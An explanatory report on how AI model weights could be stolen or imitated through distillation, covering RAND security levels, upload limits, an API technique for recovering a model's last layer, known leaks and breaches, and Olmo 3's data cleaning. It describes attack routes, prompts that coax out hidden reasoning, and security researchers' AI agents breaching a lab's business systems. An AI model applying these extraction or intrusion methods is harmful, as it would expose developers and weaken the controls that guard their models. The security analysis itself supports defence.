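# AI model weight theft, distillation and how frontier models are trained

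## What a competitor could take from an AI company

American AI companies and officials accuse competitors, chiefly in China, of stealing American AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The word "stealing" covers several acts, which give the competitor very different things. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in an Economist article reprinted by Mint that "China is, in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models." Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and whoever holds them can run the model. Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) rejects that description in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the legal research institute LawAI, arguing that the developers at issue never get the weights and that to them "the model is still a black box." They send the model questions, as customers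 do, and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

The two largely agree about what happened. McGuire was talking about distillation, and by saying "in effect" he conceded that nobody took a file. They disagree about whether collecting enough of a model's answers amounts to having the model.

### How developers build a model and sell access to it

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units joined in layers. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. The largest models may have trillions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the weights during training whenever the model makes mistakes, until its performance improves, so programmers don't write them by hand.

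A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, the model computes $p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$.

Developers produce $\theta$ in two phases. In pre-training, the first and largest run, the model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text, including much of the public internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a "base model", which has broad knowledge but does not yet reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model useful. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on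 example requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is to repair a program, for example, the score may depend only on whether the program passes its tests.

The owner then decides who gets $\theta$. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run the model on their own machines. A closed model stays on computers that its owner or partners control, and customers can use it only through a service. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, treats openness as a range, because developers can publish weights, code, training data and documentation to varying degrees. A developer may therefore publish a model's weights but keep its recipe secret.

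Businesses usually reach a closed model through its API, the interface through which software sends requests and receives answers. A programming tool, for example, might send a file and an instruction and receive text. Customers do not receive the weights or the training data. With most closed models, they also do not receive the full reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that the model writes before its answer. Ordinary customers do not normally see the full table of token probabilities either.

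Suppose a company sells a closed coding model of this kind. A customer gives the model a bug report, and it finds the bug in a large program, fixes it and runs the tests. A rival wants a model just as good.

### Copying the weights

A rival that obtains a model's weights has the same model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) estimated that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, which makes stealing them difficult but possible. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board. She told the senators that a thief would gain the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and could then modify the model.

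A rival that stole a model's weights would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model. The owner could not see what the rival did with the copy or take it back. The rival could also run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to its commercial version, a danger that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes. The stolen model might be more advanced than any on sale. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes internal models as attractive targets, including future releases still in testing and specialised models that power AI research.

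The rival still needs enough chips to serve its users, and software that fits the model's architecture, the design that determines how the numbers combine. It also needs a product built around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A coding product needs software that opens files, runs commands and passes the results back to the model.

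The file also contains only the result of training, not the instructions for repeating it. When the owner releases a better coding model, the rival must steal again, improve its copy through its own post-training or learn to pre-train a successor to keep up. For the current generation, though, stealing the weights leaves the rival with less work than any other theft would. Toner describes frontier weights as the property that AI companies most need to protect.

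### Collecting the answers

The rival could instead open accounts, send the coding model a long series of programming tasks and save each request and its answer. It would then have a large set of tasks with better solutions than its own model can produce. The rival can't run this text as a model, so it would have to use it to train one, the "student" to the coding model's "teacher". It might have pre-trained the student itself or started from an open-weight model. In 2025 more than half of commercially available foundation models, the general models on which others build, were open-weight, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

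Our rival could use the closed model for more than producing training examples. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes developers who use a stronger model to remove errors and duplicates from their training data, or to grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Some grading takes a very capable model, such as judging whether a program still has all its features after translation into another programming language.

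Distillation mostly saves a competitor expenses that the model's owner has already paid. According to the Economist article, American labs pay mathematicians and other experts to write step-by-step solutions, and they let models attempt tasks repeatedly to find out what works. The copier collects a finished solution without going through the failed attempts. The owner's chips also do the computing to produce it, which matters to Chinese companies that are short of chips.

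The savings from distillation have limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in *Adversarial Distillation* that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that synthetic data (text that models generate for training) is arguably the most useful everyday way to improve a model. But he adds that architecture remains crucial, that some data must still come from people, and that new methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning can change the field. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot copy an entire model.

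The rival ends up with a new model that has its own weights and probably resembles the coding model most closely on the kinds of task the rival asked about. The rival still had to find or pre-train a base model, post-train it and build the product. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself move the student beyond the best models already in use.

Distillers may be able to see more of a model's hidden output than Sokhansanj suggests. He wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning or token probabilities, and that the case would be different if they did. CNAS holds that carefully written requests can still trick American models into revealing their reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused distillers of extracting protected reasoning traces, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.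 If the companies are right, some distillers have seen more than an ordinary customer sees. However, a reasoning trace is text that the model produced, and it does not contain the weights.

McGuire's "in effect" has a serious argument behind it. CNAS points out that companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, and that distillation bypasses those defences because it needs no access to the weights. Weights are valuable for what the model can do, so a rival that acquires the same abilities has acquired most of the value. The argument depends on how much ability the student model gains. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason they keep pace. CNAS considers the threat far more serious, but concedes that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled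 data, and that outsiders lack the materials to do so.

### Taking data, code or know-how

The rival could also try to take what the company used to make the model. Toner sorts this into training data, hardware designs and what she calls algorithmic secrets: model architectures, the order of steps in a training recipe, practical tips and untested research ideas. A few sentences from an internal message may be enough to reveal an algorithmic secret, and researchers often carry these secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. Training data is bulkier and includes huge collections of text, examples that people wrote for particular uses, and rankings of competing answers.

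If a rival obtains the owner's practice bugs, the tests that show whether each repair works, and the code that runs the reinforcement learning, it still has no coding model. It must supply a base model, chips and engineers, and then do the training itself. Even if it repeated the owner's training faithfully, its model would have different weights and behave somewhat differently, because training involves chance. A rival that had only a sentence about which method worked would have even more to do, but it could avoid months of failed experiments.

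Know-how can stay useful longer than stolen model weights, because a rival can apply it to later models. Toner notes that chip designs are of limited value without access to leading-edge factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Know-how also spreads legitimately, through published research and people changing jobs, and rivals make their own discoveries. Toner warned the senators against assuming that Chinese advances come only from theft. A rival's use of a good method is therefore weak evidence of theft.

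### The claim under examination

There is no public evidence that a rival is running weights stolen from a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds models at or near the highest level of general capability. The broader claim that no weights are being stolen is too broad to test. Rivals train their own models, some of them partly on the outputs of other companies' models.

This does not rule out other thefts, which have certainly happened. Toner's list of trade secrets taken from top firms includes algorithmic secrets, hardware information and training data, but no frontier model's weights. The claim also covers only the public record, and an intelligence service or a company may know more than it has published.

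A single well-documented case would overturn the first part. A lab or a government might show that a file of weights had left the lab's systems and reached a competitor, or a technical comparison might show that a rival's model derives from the stolen file. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so an American lab can download them and compare them with its own. That check would miss a copy that a rival kept private. It might also miss a stolen model used only as a teacher, because the rival could train a student on all of its token probabilities and hidden reasoning, then release the student with entirely different weights.

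The labs' silence is weak evidence that nothing has been stolen, because a lab that could not keep out spies from the most capable states might not notice them either. ProtoThema relays a Financial Times report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, which would leave them exposed to espionage by those states. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report offers no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's models, according to *חשש בארה"ב* from the Israeli news site ynet.

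The distillation campaigns that American labs describe are some evidence against a hidden theft. A company that already held the weights of the best American model would have little reason to collect that model's answers through large numbers of false accounts. The campaigns are weaker evidence against theft by a state agency that kept the model from its country's companies.

The best evidence for the second part, training on another model's outputs, would be server logs, account records and the training data itself. IBTimes UK notes that similar answers alone do not establish it. In one case, involving the American company xAI, the evidence is an admission. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* recounts that when OpenAI's lawyer pressed Elon Musk on the witness stand about whether xAI, his company, had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." Evidence that a rival had merely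 relabelled someone else's model, or had never had the computing power to train its own, would count against this part of the claim.

"Partly" is hard to define even with full records. Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to write a first batch of data, trains a small document-reading model on it, uses the small model to prepare a much larger collection, and trains a new model from scratch on that collection. He asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. Under the broadest definition it is, although GPT wrote none of the text in the larger collection.

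## How model weights could be stolen, and the known cases

The machines that answer a company's customers have to hold a working copy of the model's weights in their chips' memory, so the company cannot lock the weights away and still sell the model. A thief needs access to only one of the settings where the weights are used, so the developer has to guard them all. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five: the training run, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public API, and any installation that another organisation runs on its own premises.

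The RAND team still thought weights were easier to protect than the other things a rival might want. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model can use its outputs without having access to the weights file.

### Four routes to the file

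RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and catalogued 38 methods of attack. It kept a method on the list if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public. Most of the 38 methods involve one of four broad routes: an insider, a network break-in, a supplier or cloud partner, or accidental release.

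An insider is an employee or contractor who already has access or can get it without arousing suspicion. A foreign agency might bribe or blackmail such a person, or get its own candidate hired. The experts disagreed widely about how practical these methods are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

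An outsider can break in through the network, for example by exploiting a flaw in the company's software or tricking an employee out of a password, and then work towards the machines holding the weights. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. States have an advantage because they stockpile tools for exploiting such flaws and use them against many targets, so one more operation takes few extra resources.

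Attackers can avoid a company's own defences by going through a supplier. In 2020 hackers whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in routine updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then chose targets among them, including several US government departments.

AI companies' most important suppliers are the cloud providers whose data centres run the models. The online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its computing provider. It argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, and that it probably could not. An Anthropic employee replied that they had the impression the company did meet its standard, which covers partners'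 employees who can touch the machines but have no permission to access the weights. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the contracts and controls are private.

A company can also accidentally leak its weights by setting permissions wrongly or leaving a less protected copy somewhere. If it shares the weights, any recipient may pass them on.

Spending heavily to block one of these routes does not close the others. A company with excellent network security might still lose its weights because someone forgot about a second copy. RAND also listed distillation as an attack because it defined its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. Distillation differs from stealing the weights, as the previous section explained, but a lab's security team may well be responsible for stopping both.

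### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped attackers into five classes by their money, skill and patience, and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class and weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the defences that RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
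| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits outgoing data, isolated storage, four independent layers |
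| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Levels four and five differ in how much an agency wants a particular target. Level four should stop the kind of operation that, according to RAND, attackers can run more than 100 times a year. Level five is for the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most, and a frontier model could plausibly be the target of one.

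In 2024 RAND judged level five impossible to achieve. It also thought that no company could use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the defences on the list did not yet exist in usable form. Many experts wanted confidential computing soon. It protects data even while a chip is working on it, so someone who controls the surrounding machine cannot simply read the weights.

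These levels are based on expert opinion, not experiments. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the highest ones. Some thought the level-three measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says the lists are a starting point for security teams and are not meant as a complete standard.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the scale to the know-how behind the models. It identifies 44 methods of attack and finds that know-how is in one respect harder to protect than weights, because a company can't confine it to a few guarded places. The study's participants rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

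Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up knowledge of a valuable method so that few people know all of it. At the upper security levels, this would mean shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its know-how at level two. However, weights and know-how can't be fully separated, because a thief who has the weights can also learn something about the methods that produced them.

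### What the labs have built since 2024

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls when it released Claude Opus 4. Two people must authorise access to the model's weights, and the company's machines may run only approved software. In its full report on the measures, Anthropic said they were meant to protect weights from attackers who do not work for a state. This goal roughly matches RAND's third level and leaves out the Chinese agencies that worry American officials most.

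The gap had not closed by late 2026. The Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the US National Security Council, told the newspaper that neither company fully met even level three, according to ynet. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Newsit reports. Anthropic acknowledged that it must invest more to withstand advanced state attackers and called protecting the strongest models a national security matter. OpenAI said that security was among its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some using AI.

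Better security takes time away from building models, so a lab in a close race has a reason to put it off. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesman said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for using its development computers.

Anthropic's published goals show how uncertain the upper levels are. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and that it could not assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. By August it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security practices, and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". Most of that work went into measuring how much these practices reduced productivity, and physical security had received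 less attention.

In a separate project called provable inference, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This check could reveal that someone had swapped or altered the model, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

Anthropic has also changed its commitments. Its earlier safety policy required it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The new policy recommends RAND's level four for the industry, which thezvi approves of in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also requires protection against insiders, and recommends that the industry guard against them up to and including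 the chief executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4, in force from 8 July.

If no lab will pay for level-four security unless its rivals do, someone has to coordinate them. In separate work, RAND researchers outlined four ways to do this. A government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or make security a condition of selling to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify its members. Companies could also continue to regulate themselves, with the government sharing intelligence and technical help.

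### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model is an enormous file, so stealing one takes much longer than stealing an email archive or a page of source code, which takes seconds. The extra time gives defenders an advantage that most security teams do not have.

The time needed depends on three numbers. If a model has $P$ weights, each takes up $b$ bytes, and the thief can send $r$ bits per second, the transfer takes

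$$t = \frac{8Pb}{r}$$

seconds, because a byte has eight bits. A trillion weights at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, which many home connections reach, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, about 93 days. A thief would have to stay hidden for all that time, and the stolen model might be out of date by the end.

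Anthropic's 2025 controls include a preliminary version of this defence. The company restricts the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold its weights and can block traffic when the volume looks unusual. It expects to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed.

Capping outbound data is difficult because a company that sells answers must send data out all day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Ordinary compression reduces this to about two bytes a word, or 200 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic to hide a model would need five days to send out our one-terabyte file. Usage has grown since then, but a company can divide the traffic among many data centres and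 cap each one separately.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in detail that limiting how much data can leave a lab can still protect the weights, at least for its best model. Under a standard training recipe, a model sees about 20 tokens of text for every weight it has. Redwood argues that customers are unlikely to run the best model on vastly more text than that, because the lab would then do better to spend more on training. Most of the tokens a model processes are input, which need not leave the building. The number of tokens it writes over its lifetime may therefore be of the same order of magnitude as the number of its weights.

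The company could shrink the outgoing text much further with a second, weaker model whose theft it could tolerate. Copies of the weaker model sit both inside and outside the guarded data centre and predict what the strong model will write. The guarded machines then need to send only the information that corrects the prediction, so an easily predicted word takes almost no data. In Redwood Research's optimistic case, each token takes a tenth of a bit on average. The company could then send out 80 trillion tokens, about 600 days of output at Altman's 2024 figure, before the traffic equalled the size of our one-terabyte model.

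Redwood Research estimated a chance of about 25% that such a scheme could cheaply rule out theft by anyone who hasn't physically entered the data centre, and about 60% that serious work on compression and upload limits would provide a useful line of defence. The scheme works less well for a lab's cheaper models, because they may generate far more tokens than they have weights. It also cannot stop an intruder from secretly running the model on the owner's machines without taking the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

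### Recovering part of a model through its API

A model's answers can also reveal information about its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers of a commercial API could work out the exact contents of one layer of a closed model without breaking into any systems.

The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The internal state is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is called the model's width. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the last layer is a table $W$ with $V$ rows and $d$ columns, and the scores are

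$$z = Wh$$

where $h$ is the internal state for the text so far. The width might be a few thousand, while the vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens or more. So although each answer comes with 100,000 scores, those scores contain only a few thousand independent numbers.

Suppose a very small model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Every list of five scores it produces is then a mixture of the same two basic lists. Someone who collects many lists will find that, in any three, at least one is a mixture of the other two, and can conclude that the width is two.

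The researchers did this at full scale by sending many different requests, arranging the resulting lists of scores as the columns of a large table $Q$, and calculating how many of the columns were independent. This number, called the rank, grows with the number of requests until it reaches $d$, then stays there. The same calculation yields the last layer $W$, up to an unknown mixing of its columns, because $WH$ and $(WG)(G^{-1}H)$ give identical scores for any invertible table $G$.

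The APIs did not return complete lists of scores, but customers could at that time reconstruct them by combining features the providers offered for other purposes. For under $20 in API charges, Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found, but did not publish, the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its entire last layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

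Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it much more expensive. It now matters mainly as proof that weights can leak through ordinary use. The method can recover only the last layer, which in a model with a trillion weights, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000 would hold 2 billion weights, or 0.2% of the total. It can't reach the earlier layers because they apply nonlinear steps that destroy the simple relation between state and scores.

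### Cases in which weights got out

Weights are known to have left a developer's control twice, neither time through a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link for the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely to be recalled. Meta had given many outsiders access to the weights, and at least one of them evidently passed the files on.

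The second case came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. The customer had received the weights from Mistral to run on its own machines.

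RAND cites these two leaks when it writes that one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly in "at least one known case (and arguably two)". Both became public because the leaker wanted everyone to have the weights. A rival that took weights for its own use would not want to share them.

### Cases in which something else got out

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while he was building an AI business in China. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together on a training run. A company with those files would have learned how to build better machines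 for training, but the trade secrets that prosecutors listed did not include a model's weights.

The Cipher Brief also notes that a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. According to The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. No theft of weights has been reported. OpenAI's managers told employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer information had been taken.

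In March 2026, documents describing Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos leaked. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in them of unprecedented cyber risks. Anthropic also accidentally exposed some of its own source code that year. Neither the documents nor the code contained weights, but a rival could study the code to improve the software around its own model.

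Outsiders then gained access to Mythos itself. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that a small group guessed the model's online location. The group had information about Anthropic's other models from a breach at Mercor, which produces AI training data, and one member had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group could use Mythos but did not obtain a copy of it.

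Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what may be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets software access a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and shut off access within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

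The group had the same access as a customer, but without the restrictions, and lost it once Anthropic acted. Anthropic could not have cut off someone who had the weights. But the company did not discover the misuse itself, even though it lasted for weeks and involved one of its most capable models.

Two more incidents followed in October 2026. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said that no weights, source code or conversations were exposed, that Cathedral had overstated the risk, and that the researchers had broken the rules of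 its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. The systems the agents reached were well separated from where Anthropic keeps its models.

In the same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, 2026). If the accusation is true, the device could have picked up plans and research ideas, the kind of secret that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider very hard to contain.

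### How much the silence proves

No foreign state or rival company is publicly known to have taken a frontier lab's weights. The less likely such a theft is to become public, the less reassuring this is.

Some people in the industry have reasoned badly about the risk of theft. Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, interviewed insiders at leading labs for an investigation it coordinated with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that one security official saw no reason to worry about Chinese theft because the lab had not seen any Chinese models that resembled its own. According to Jeremie Harris, the firm's chief executive, the reasoning was that the Chinese must not have stolen anything because no Chinese model on the public rankings matched the lab's quality.

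The story is second-hand, and Gladstone did not name the lab, but the official's mistake is clear. An intelligence agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep it off public rankings, because publishing its results would prompt the victim to look for a breach. The agency could still use the model for hacking or analysis, or give it to a few trusted engineers.

A simple calculation separates the two kinds of theft. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the record, that a theft has taken place, and let $s$ be the probability that such a theft would have left no public trace by now. If we assume that an innocent world produces no false alarms, the probability of theft after we observe silence is

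$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)}$$

Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that a theft has happened. If a state's secret theft would stay hidden nine times in ten, the lack of public reports lowers the estimate only to about 18%. If the thief would have released the model publicly, there might be only a one in twenty chance of hearing nothing, and the estimate falls to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion about secret theft changes little unless one thinks such thefts usually come to light.

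RAND gives reasons to think the known cases are incomplete. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The SolarWinds hackers spent months inside their targets, which included government departments and security companies, before a victim noticed.

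A victim that does notice may also keep quiet, either to avoid alarming customers and investors or because investigators ask it to wait. OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the news for more than a year. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, required large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but it counted the theft of weights only if death or bodily injury resulted.

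There are some reasons to give the silence more weight. American labs have publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, and proof of outright theft would help their case for tougher government action far more than counts of suspicious accounts do. Anthropic has also voluntarily disclosed embarrassing failures, including the contractors' use of Mythos. And while a theft that served one agency could remain among a few dozen people, one that served a whole national industry would involve engineers at several companies, any of whom might talk or change employers.

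By contrast, Edouard Harris, Gladstone's technology chief, told The Washington Times that what American labs develop "is just being stolen on a routine basis". He gave no example of stolen weights, and his words could also refer to research ideas and code, for which there is much better evidence of theft. Google DeepMind responded that it takes security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer the newspaper's request for comment.

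The security official's rule can also wrongly suggest theft. Chinese developers now publish models that come within months of the American frontier, and the rule would count this as a sign of theft. But those developers have their own data, chips and researchers, and a company could get the same high score with stolen weights or with weights it trained itself.

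## Collecting and cleaning the training data

A company that trains its own model needs text, and anyone can download a great deal of it. The non-profit Common Crawl has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes the copies in large batches called snapshots. A frontier lab and a university group can start from the same files. Much of the difference between their models comes from which pages they discard and what they mix with the rest, and most developers keep these choices secret.

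*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built two models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The institute released the training data and code along with the weights. Both models are far smaller than a frontier model, so the figures below probably understate what the richest labs do.

### Cleaning the web

A saved web page contains menus, advertising and layout code as well as the text people read, so the first step is to extract the text. The Olmo team did this for 104 snapshots, running to the end of 2024, and got 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules then removed sites on a blocklist for spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything that wasn't in English. These rules removed 84.6% of the documents, presumably including some good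 writing in other languages.

Many of the remaining pages were copies, because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly and sites copy each other. Exact copies are easy to find. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each document's text, and identical documents have identical hashes. A news story that appears on two sites under different headers has two different hashes, so the team had to find such near copies by comparing the short phrases in each document. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of phrases in two documents, their similarity is

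$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two articles of 1,000 phrases each that share 900 have 1,100 different phrases between them, so their similarity is about 0.82.

Checking every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take nearly $10^{20}$ comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them. It runs every phrase in a document through a random hash function and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals $J$, so a modest number of these values per document is enough to pick out likely copies, which the software then checks in full. In a last pass, the team cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as standard page footers, and kept at least one copy of each.

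| Stage | Documents left | Share of the original crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted web pages | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After the simple rules | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |

The team also collected 238 million academic PDFs with its own web crawler, which identified itself, obeyed sites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. Extracting the text and removing spam and foreign-language files left 160 million. Removing near copies left 156 million, and removing documents with sensitive personal information, such as bank statements, left 148 million. Further filtering, such as removing files that were more than 30% tables, left 108 million.

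### Choosing the mixture

The cleaned collection held 9.3 trillion tokens, more than the team planned to use. To choose among the web pages, the team first sorted them into 24 topics and scored each page's quality with a small program trained on examples of good and bad text. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. The good ones came from a forum where people explain things in simple language and from three collections that consist largely of text generated by OpenAI's models. One of the three, WildChat, contains a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. A program trained partly on chatbot answers therefore helped choose even the human-written pages that Olmo 3 learned from.

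To decide how much data to use from each source, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each about a thousandth the size of the larger Olmo 3, on different mixtures. They used these models' scores to predict how any other mixture would perform, then searched for the best one. It contained much more science and software than the web does. In a trial with a larger model, the new web mixture improved most of the 54 test results but made 13 worse.

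The mixture can include the same text more than once. In one example from the paper, it drops the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic's text and includes the highest-scoring 5% seven times. The team found this worked better than taking one copy of everything above a threshold.

| Source | Tokens in the cleaned collection | Tokens in the training mixture | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
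| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers with their formulas intact | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

Program code tripled, and general web text shrank by almost half. The list contains no collection of commercial books, whose use has caused some of the closed labs' most expensive legal trouble.

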